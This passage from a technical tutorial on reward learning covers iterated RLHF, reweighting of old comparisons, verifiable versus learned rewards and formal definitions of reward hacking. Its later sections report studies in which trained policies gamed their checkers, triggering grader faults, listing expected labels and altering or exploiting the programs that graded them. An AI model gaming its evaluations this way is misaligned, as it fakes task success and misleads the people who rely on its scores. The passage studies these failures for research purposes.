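The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the slope condition, but only barely when gaps are large. The slope of the logistic function is about 0.2 at a gap of 1 and about 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Since the bound contains $1/\alpha^2$, widening the range of gaps from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by about 19 million. When one trajectory is far better than another, nearly everyone chooses it, so the answers contain little information about the size of the gap. The interface makes this worse by comparing everything with the same random trajectory, because the gap grows as the policy improves. Christiano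 and colleagues avoided this by comparing the policy's clips with each other.

Realisability fails if preferences are circular, as when answer A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. For such cases Wang and colleagues propose a different goal, the *von Neumann winner*, a randomised policy whose trajectories are preferred at least half the time on average to those of any other policy. If the three preferences in the example are equally strong, this policy gives each answer a probability of one third. When preferences depend only on how a trajectory ends, two copies of a learner can find this policy by competing, with a reward for whichever copy's trajectory is preferred. This method needs no reward model, but the reward still changes during training because each copy's reward depends on the other's changing policy. It also needs one comparison in every episode, so it loses the saving in labels.

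### Repeating RLHF in rounds

Developers of language models usually update the reward in rounds instead of continuously. Each round repeats the RLHF pipeline with new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how best to do this, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the labeller. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policy could move far from the reference. Most of the results are averages over eight runs.

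The team varied three parts of the procedure:

| Part | Options | Outcome after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Newest round only; equal-sized sample from all rounds; all rounds together | All rounds together gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward used for training | Newest model; mean or lowest score of all models so far; one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
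| Starting policy for each round | Last round's policy; a mixture of its starting and final parameters; the supervised model | The supervised model was the most reliable |

Repeating the pipeline reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model still had positive gold scores at that divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most of the gain came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained in the fourth, whichever options the team chose.

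Each round adds labels, so part of this improvement could come from having more data. The runs that used only the newest comparisons are a cleaner test, because each reward model was fitted to only one round's labels. These runs still did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so fresh comparisons help even without an increase in their number. The amount of data also matters, since fitting the reward model to all four rounds together worked better than fitting it to a sample the size of one round, although it took up to four times as much computation.

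Combining reward models worked less well than combining their training data when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or lowest score from all the reward models trained so far came close to the best method by the fourth round.

The choice of starting policy had the most striking effect. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies trained with the same data strategy but restarted from the supervised model improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute this difference to falling entropy, the loss of variety that Christiano and colleagues had tried to prevent with their bonus. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters led to steady gains, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did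 not recover.

Restarting the policy each round discards its previous training and keeps only the better reward model. This limits how much the policy can improve, since it has to relearn the same things within the same number of steps. Wolf and colleagues expect mixing to become more competitive with larger reward models, because the policy overoptimises them less in each round. But their models were small and the labels came from another network, so the number of useful rounds could differ in practice.

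### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels cost money and time. Ackermann and colleagues, who showed that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses can be wrong for later ones even with unlimited data, propose refitting it without any new labels. They use the same correction that lets PPO reuse old samples, but apply it to the reward model's loss. For a comparison from the starting policy $\pi^1$, the weight under the current policy $\pi^i$ is

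$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)}$$

Old pairs of responses get more weight the more likely the current policy would be to generate them. The probability that people prefer one response to the other does not depend on which policy generated them, so it cancels out of the weights. With these weights, the average loss on old comparisons equals the expected loss on comparisons of the current policy's responses.

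Training on the first version of the earlier reward model, which gave a fixed number of points per line, led to a policy that answers A 63 percent of the time, B 1 percent and C 36 percent. An old comparison of A with B now has a weight of about 0.03, and one of A with C has a weight of about 38. Of 1,000 old pairs, about 468 compare A with B and only 12 compare A with C, but those 12 account for 95 percent of the total weight. The refit therefore concentrates on comparing A with C, as it should, but it depends on just 12 human answers. With only 100 old pairs, there is a 30 percent chance that none compares A with C, in which case weighting cannot help.

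The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues grows in proportion to the largest weight $W$ and includes a term proportional to $W/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. If $W$ rises from 1 to 38, keeping this term constant takes about 1,400 times as many comparisons.

For long responses the weights would be far more extreme, so the team raised them to a small power $\eta$, which makes them more equal but adds some bias. In the language model experiments $\eta$ was 0.001. If both responses in a pair have become $e^{50}$ times more probable, the exact weight is $e^{100}$, and raising it to this power reduces it to $e^{0.1}\approx1.1$. The team also replaced the old policy's distribution in the denominator with a mixture of 90 percent old and 10 percent new, which caps the ratio at 10 before the power is applied.

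In theory the reward model needs a refit after every policy update, but that would take too much computation. In practice, training runs in two or three stages. In each stage, PPO trains the policy on 100,000 samples before a weighted refit of the reward model, which needs no new labels. The KL penalty in the next stage measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, since the refitted reward should be most accurate near the latest policy. The program also resets the optimiser and PPO's value network, which had learned to predict the old reward. Refitting more often, after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples, gave worse results, possibly because the value network is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

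The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold model with 8 billion parameters preferred to the dataset's reference responses.

| Task and model | Supervised | DPO | One reward model | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
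| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The gains over standard training are large for summaries and small for chat. On summaries, the three-stage runs used the same 300,000 policy samples as the standard PPO runs, so longer training does not explain the difference. Only the first row averages several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate was 57.0 percent for standard PPO and 70.4 percent for three stages.

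It is less clear that the weights caused these gains. In a separate set of single runs on summaries, standard PPO won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Changing only the reference policy for the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, raised this to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with two stages and 71.7 percent with three, so roughly two thirds of the three-stage improvement came with the new reference policy. Weakening the original penalty did not achieve the same result, so the moving reference does more than loosen the constraint. The ablation table has no refit with equal weights, which would show how much the weighting adds. With $\eta$ at 0.001 the weights are nearly equal, and raising it to 0.03 showed no consistent trend.

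### New labels compared with new weights

Weighting can only use responses that people have already compared. In the line-counting example, 1,000 old pairs contain about 12 comparisons of A with C, and 27 new pairs from the current policy would contain as many. If the policy has learned to write something that doesn't appear in the old data, only new labels can show whether people like it. Weighting also requires the probability of every old response under the policy that wrote it, so it doesn't work with comparisons of responses from unknown models.

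The main argument for weighting is cost, which depends on the task. For their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one run cost about \$25. They saw little reason to reduce the number of labels much further. Weighting has more to offer when each comparison takes far more than a few seconds, as with two long answers to a technical question. The two approaches are also easy to combine. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by fitting to old and new comparisons together, and weights could adjust how much each round counts.

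### Recalibrating against measured outcomes

A learned reward can stand in for human judgement, or for a true reward that a program could measure but that is too expensive to measure for every sample. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to propose changes to how other language models are trained. The true reward is the improvement in the other model's validation loss, and measuring it takes a full training run. They estimate that testing the 25,600 proposals of a typical reinforcement learning run would take more than a million GPU-hours and cost over \$16 million.

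Their system, LM2LM, uses a second language model to predict the improvement. This model stays frozen, but its prompt contains records of real experiments, so adding records changes its predictions without refitting. The prompt starts with 100 records. At three points during training, the system takes the current policy's proposals with the highest predicted gains, runs them, and adds the measured results to the prompt. In total, the system uses 200 real training runs, while the frozen model scores about 24,600 proposals. The reward function stays fixed between updates, as it does between stages in Ackermann and colleagues' method.

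To test the effect of the updates, Lin and colleagues trained another policy with only the original 100 records. Its predictor ranked 72 percent of pairs of proposals correctly at step 16 but only 37 percent at step 128. This was worse than guessing, so training was pushing the policy towards the worse proposals. With updates, accuracy at step 128 was still 61 percent. The two policies were writing different proposals by then, but the updated records also gave higher accuracy on identical proposals at step 96, at 61 percent compared with 46 percent for the original records.

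For example, the predicted normalised gain from one change to an optimiser was between 0.7 and 1.25, but the measured gain was −1.46. Without updates to the predictor, this change grew from 30 to 79 percent of the policy's proposals for that family of models by step 64. With updates, the first round of real runs included the change, and its share fell to 8 percent.

Which proposals the system tested mattered as much as when it tested them. The average improvement on held-out tasks was 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte when the system tested the highest-rated proposals, and 10.8 when it tested random ones from the current policy. Adding 100 random records at the start and never updating them gave 14.8. The useful data were therefore about the proposals that training was about to reinforce, and fresh data alone was not enough. Christiano and colleagues had instead looked for samples on which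 reward networks disagreed, but this method would miss a proposal that all the networks overrate. Testing the highest-rated samples can catch such errors only if the test measures the true reward and does not share the predictor's mistakes.

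## Experiments that compare known and learned rewards

Researchers can measure how much performance is lost by using a learned reward if they train the same policy twice with the same optimiser, once on the known reward and once on a learned one. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. They treated each task's built-in score as the true reward. They hid this score from the policies trained on comparisons and used it only to evaluate them.

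### Games and simulated robots

On eight robot tasks, training on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons of clips gave nearly the same average results as training on the true reward, but was less stable. In other runs, a program compared the clips using their true rewards. With 1,400 of these error-free labels, the learned reward produced slightly better policies than the true reward did.

This is odd, because the labels contained no information beyond the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better *shaped*, meaning that it gave positive scores to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward as well as to the high reward itself. If an agent has to make ten correct choices in a row to score a point, and an untrained policy makes each with probability one half, only about one attempt in 1,000 scores a point. If the reward also scores an attempt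 with six correct choices above one with five, the policy can learn from almost every batch.

Human labellers can add reward shaping of their own. In Enduro, a driving game, random exploration rarely gets the agent past another car. The labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing one, and the resulting policy beat the one trained on the game's score. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the team asked labellers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their labels worked much better than the program's labels. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

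The other Atari results were mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents trained on the learned reward performed as well or nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. They took longer to reach that level on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. With human labels, the Qbert agent failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

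The robot comparison also slightly favours the learned reward. The standard tasks penalise large torques, but the team removed that penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

### The same recipe on language models

For language models, comparing a published RLVR model with a published RLHF model reveals little about the effect of the reward, because the two usually also differ in their prompts, optimiser and length of training. Yin and colleagues kept the optimiser and the number of prompts constant, and varied the reward and the source of the prompts separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 prompts from one of three sources: competition maths problems, questions from many subjects collected from the web, and open-ended chat requests. The first two came with reference answers. A rule-based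 checker scored the maths answers, and a small language model compared answers to the web questions with the references. A published reward model could score responses to prompts from all three sources without using reference answers.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
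| Maths | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Model comparing answers | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The runs in the second and third rows used the same maths problems in the same order and differed only in the reward. Their MATH500 scores differ by 1 point, or five problems out of 500. The standard error of each score is about 1.8 points, and two runs of another configuration with different random seeds differed by 2 points, so the 1-point difference is not evidence that either reward is better. The policy trained on chat prompts did as well, although only about 4 percent of those prompts concerned mathematics.

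The checker did seem to help on AIME, a set of harder competition problems. But when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the order reversed. The checker run scored 13.5, the run using the reward model on maths prompts scored 14.9, and the run using the reward model on chat prompts scored 15.7.

On open-ended conversation, the policy trained on chat prompts with the reward model won 61.2 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 29.9 percent for the policy trained on maths prompts with the checker. These runs differ in both prompts and reward. Replacing the checker with the reward model on the same maths prompts adds only 4.4 points, and then replacing the maths prompts with chat prompts adds the other 26.9. On the web prompts, changing the reward adds 12.7 points. A reward model therefore seems to help conversation mainly when answers to the prompts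 can differ in more than their final result. The checker can't be used on the chat prompts, because they have no answers to check.

When the team trained on maths and chat prompts together, scoring the maths half with the checker instead of the reward model raised MATH500 from 78.6 to 81.0 but lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0 to 46.5. Training with the checker first and the reward model afterwards gave the highest MATH500 score, 83.2, but took twice as many updates.

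### What the comparison leaves open

A language model judged both chat benchmarks. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, one AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the other from 29.9 to 8.9. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on which model judges.

The runs also lasted only 60 rounds of sampling, without a KL penalty, so they don't show whether the true reward would eventually fall. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, which excludes the very long reasoning for which developers often use checkers.

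The reward model had also already learned from a large set of preference data, so the runs that used it drew on more data than the 5,000 prompts counted for each run. Training with two smaller reward models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, gave similar MATH500 scores and AlpacaEval scores of about 54, but these models had learned from the same preference data. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from this data, which would explain why it can replace the checker.

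Almost any reward may also have raised the maths scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which random rewards improved an earlier Qwen maths model by 21.4 points on MATH500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. The model may have seen the test problems before, or the training may have amplified a useful habit it already had. Other model families gained little from random rewards. Yin and colleagues did not test random rewards. When they repeated their experiment on a Llama model, its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to only 46.8 with the checker and 47.8 with the reward model. Those gains are small enough to be partly noise. In their AIME tests, accuracy also rose on the 2026 exam, which is newer than the Qwen3 models, and this gives some reassurance that the gains did not come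 only from problems the models had already seen.

### Two kinds of error in a reward

Developers often choose known rewards because they expect them to be hard to exploit. Whether they are depends on the kind of error. Let $r$ be the reward the policy receives, $r_{\text{target}}$ the quantity that the developers set out to measure, and $r^*$ the true reward. The total error then splits into two parts:

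$$r-r^*=\underbrace{(r-r_{\text{target}})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{(r_{\text{target}}-r^*)}_{\text{specification}}$$

| Reward | Target | Estimation error | Specification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the boat race | Points in the game | None | Circling earns more than finishing |
| Answer checker | Whether the final answer matches the key | Rejecting "0.5" when the key is "1/2" | Ignoring faulty working |
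| Reward model | Which response people prefer | Wrong scores on unfamiliar responses | People prefer some responses that only look good |

More comparisons can reduce a reward model's estimation error, and fixing a bug can reduce a checker's, but neither corrects a badly chosen target. A known reward avoids the error from fitting a model to a limited sample, but it can have as much specification error as a learned reward.

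An answer checker also depends on data, since somebody wrote the answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi, wrong references affect 11 percent of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. But unlike a reward model, an answer key doesn't become less accurate when the policy's responses change.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising an imperfect reward, or *proxy*, can never do harm. They call a proxy $r$ and a true reward $r^*$ *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

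$$J_r(\pi)<J_r(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{r^*}(\pi)>J_{r^*}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition covers both known and learned proxies because it uses only the two reward functions and the set of policies.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, since it never ranks two cleaning plans in the wrong order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally can also be hackable if their values differ. It is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the other two rooms, worth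 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen.

These examples assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. The condition is much harder to meet when policies can randomise. Suppose that in the three-answer example the true reward is 1 for A, which is correct, 0.5 for B, which is half right, and 0 for C, while a checker gives 1 to A and 0 to the others. A policy that always answers B has a true reward of 0.5 and a checker score of 0. A policy that answers A 30 percent of the time and C otherwise has a lower true reward, 0.3, but a higher checker score, also 0.3. The checker is therefore hackable, even though it looks sensible.

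Skalse and colleagues prove that proxy rewards are normally hackable. If the set of policies includes all small changes to some policy's behaviour, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the return under each reward increases fastest in a fixed direction. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

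Hacking is easier to rule out when the set of policies is finite. Among the three policies that always give the same answer, the checker ranks A first and B and C equal, which does not contradict the true order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the general theorem, in which a useful unhackable proxy always exists on a finite set of policies unless the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line. This helps little with neural networks, because training can change their parameters by arbitrarily small amounts.

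Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny or training would never make the harmful change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out formally. The looser definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition the checker is not hackable, since its best policy always answers A. The earlier reward model that gave C a score of 3 is hackable, even though its scores have a correlation of 0.84 with the true reward on the reference policy's answers.

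Experiments confirm that hand-written rewards can do real damage. Pan and colleagues (cited in Skalse and colleagues) wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### How often checkers are wrong

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). Gupta and Joshi collected measured rates of both errors.

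| Scorer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as verifier on MATH500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model for maths (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak rubric judge, medical questions | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak rubric judge, science questions | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The rows come from several studies with different tests, so only large differences between them are informative. Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most of these rejections to ordinary words in the response or the answer key, which cause the matching rule to fail. Settings also matter, since four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers mathematically identical to the reference.

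Unit tests for code tend to fail by accepting incorrect programs, because a handful of tests can miss a bug. On 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, a program that searched for faulty patches found one that passed the tests.

If errors are random, their effect is easy to calculate. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. The expected reward is $\rho^+$ for a wrong answer and $1-\rho^-$ for a right one, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

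$$1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

The baseline removes the constant $\rho^+$, and the expected policy gradient shrinks by the same factor as the gap. The factors are 0.90 and 0.50 for the first two rows of the table. In the three-answer example, the gradient of 0.24 on A's logit would fall to about 0.21 and 0.12. The gradient still has the correct direction, so the policy moves toward the same solution more slowly.

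Experiments roughly agree with the formula. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered a Qwen model's final MATH500 score only from 75.9 to 72.0. But a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, which the formula does not predict.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The calculation fails when the checker's errors depend on which answer the policy gives. Suppose that on a hard prompt the policy gives the right answer A with probability 0.001 and the wrong answer C with probability 0.01. The checker's only error is that it always accepts C, so it accepts only about 1 percent of the policy's wrong answers. The expected gradient on C's logit is ten times that on A's. With exact gradients, C ends up with nearly all the probability and the measured reward approaches 1, while A never reaches 1 percent. On an easier version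 of the prompt, where A starts at 0.60 and C at 0.01, the same error would do little harm because A's probability would grow much faster than C's.

In a controlled experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers altered the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks so that it accepted any response containing a particular trigger word. Accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent with one trigger word and levelled off at 64.3 percent with another. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

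Policies also find faults that nobody planted. On a logic benchmark, models trained with RLVR learned to list the expected labels instead of finding the rule behind them. One model did this on up to 74 percent of hard tasks. Training can also reward a policy for changing the program that grades it. In one such experiment, 99.9 percent of a small model's coding attempts ended up exploiting the grader, and only 1.2 percent of its solutions were correct. But in another study, only two of eight models learned to interfere with their tests. In a third, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems, and the effect did not grow over 800 updates.

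A policy can therefore exploit even a known reward. A rule-based maths checker is fairly safe because it accepts very few wrong answers. Its false negatives waste correct samples or push the policy towards a particular format, but they don't help the policy score well with a wrong answer. Known rewards are also easier to repair than learned ones once someone finds a fault. In the study of incomplete tests, fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted solutions. Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

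### When exact match is the wrong reward for exact match

Even with a reliable checker and a clear goal, the goal itself may not be the best reward for training. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The questions required several linked facts. The team used GRPO with five attempts per question and compared three known rewards:

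- **Exact match** gives 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word and 0 otherwise.
- **Word overlap** gives partial credit. If the reference is "Barack Hussein Obama" and the model answers "Barack Obama", all the answer's words are right and it contains two thirds of the reference, which gives a score of 0.8.
- **Word overlap with a floor** works the same way but gives 0.1 to a wrong answer in the correct format.

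They then measured the share of exact matches on seven sets of questions. The untrained model scored 0.092. The table gives the best result within the first 180 updates for each of three random seeds.

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Word overlap | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Word overlap with a floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

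For every seed, the policy trained on exact match scored worst on exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the cause is GRPO's comparison of answers within groups. Early in training, just under 5 percent of answers were exact matches. With five answers per group, only about one group in five would then contain both a success and a failure, even if every question were equally hard. The other groups would contribute nothing, because all their answers would have the same score. Partial credit gives many of the wrong answers different scores. The team did not record how often groups had identical scores, but the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients for every seed, as expected under this explanation.

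Most of the deficit seems to come from attempts that ended without an answer. On questions that needed several facts, the exact-match policies ran out of space or otherwise gave no answer in 22.8 percent of attempts, compared with 12.7 and 5.0 percent for the other two. When they answered after two searches, they were right slightly more often than the others.

The result needs more testing. If the reward made no difference, exact match would still come last with all three seeds one time in 27. The team also chose the best checkpoint using the same questions on which they reported results. One exact-match run recovered to 0.318 when continued to 310 updates, so training on exact match may only be slower. Larger groups might also solve the problem without changing the reward. In another study, with models of 3 billion parameters and more, training on word overlap instead did worse than training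 on exact match because the policy stopped giving answers. Adding a penalty to prevent this put word overlap ahead again.

These runs also show why developers shouldn't compare reward curves across different rewards. With seed 44, the reward with a floor produced the highest training score of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training, because it also gave credit for wrong answers in the right format. As in the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the policy learned to succeed fastest with a reward other than the one that defined success.

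### Learned scorers with a reference or a list of criteria

Like the rubrics mentioned earlier, many recent rewards combine a fixed standard with a trained model that applies it.

| Scorer | What developers fix in advance | What a trained model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Answer key and matching rule | Nothing |
| Model-based verifier | Answer key | Whether the answer matches |
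| Rubric or checklist judge | Criteria | Whether the response meets each one |
| Self-verification | Criteria | The same, using the policy itself as judge |
| Reward model | Nothing beyond the comparisons | The whole score |

A model-based verifier can recognise correct answers that a matching rule would reject. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), such verifiers raised the share of correct answers accepted on one maths dataset from 84 to 92 percent. Some of them improved the trained policy by an average of 2.3 points, but policies learned to exploit others. *TinyV* limits this risk by consulting a small model only when the rule rejects an answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a similar second check to estimate how often the rule is wrong and correct the gradient accordingly. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test is a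 poor predictor of how much it improves the trained policy. Gupta and Joshi mention a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Checklists extend this approach to prompts without a reference answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested them on instructions with constraints that a program can also check, such as length limits or required keywords. One language model wrote the criteria for each prompt and another judged the responses. The reward was based on the share of criteria met, so a response that met two out of three earned partial credit. On IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, 500 updates raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 73.9 to 85.0 percent. With the program as the reward, the model reached 88.9 percent.

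Splitting the judgement into parts makes it more reliable. When the 120-billion-parameter judge assessed each response as a whole, it recognised only 55 percent of the fully correct responses, but it recognised 86 percent of the individual criteria that a response met. If the errors on $K$ criteria are independent, the variance of their average is at most $1/(4K)$. Splitting also introduces some specification error, because a response can earn reward while breaking one of its instructions.

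Another experiment varied the criteria and the judge separately, which allows an estimate of each kind of error. The table gives IFEval scores after 200 updates.

| Source of the criteria | 20-billion-parameter judge | 120-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The score was 87.2 when a program judged responses against the true constraints, and 3.2 points lower when the larger judge used DeepSeek-R1's criteria. Correct criteria would recover 2.6 of those points and a perfect judge the other 0.6, a gain too small to distinguish from noise. Having the right criteria mattered more here than applying them without error. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem with medical rubrics. A strong judge applied the rubric well throughout training, but judges without the rubric still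 preferred the original model's response on 78.4 percent of prompts.

The policy can also act as its own judge, which avoids running a second model. The reward then depends on the parameters being trained, which breaks an assumption behind the policy gradient. An update can raise the measured reward by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient. When Dash and colleagues tried this without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 updates, which they attribute to the judge approving almost everything.

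To prevent this, they also trained the model as a judge on examples with known labels and penalised it for approving criteria in responses that had failed overall. The best version with these two measures reached 75.6 percent after 100 updates. This rose to 77.0 percent when they added examples from the current policy, labelled by its own repeated judgements, and took more votes on each criterion.
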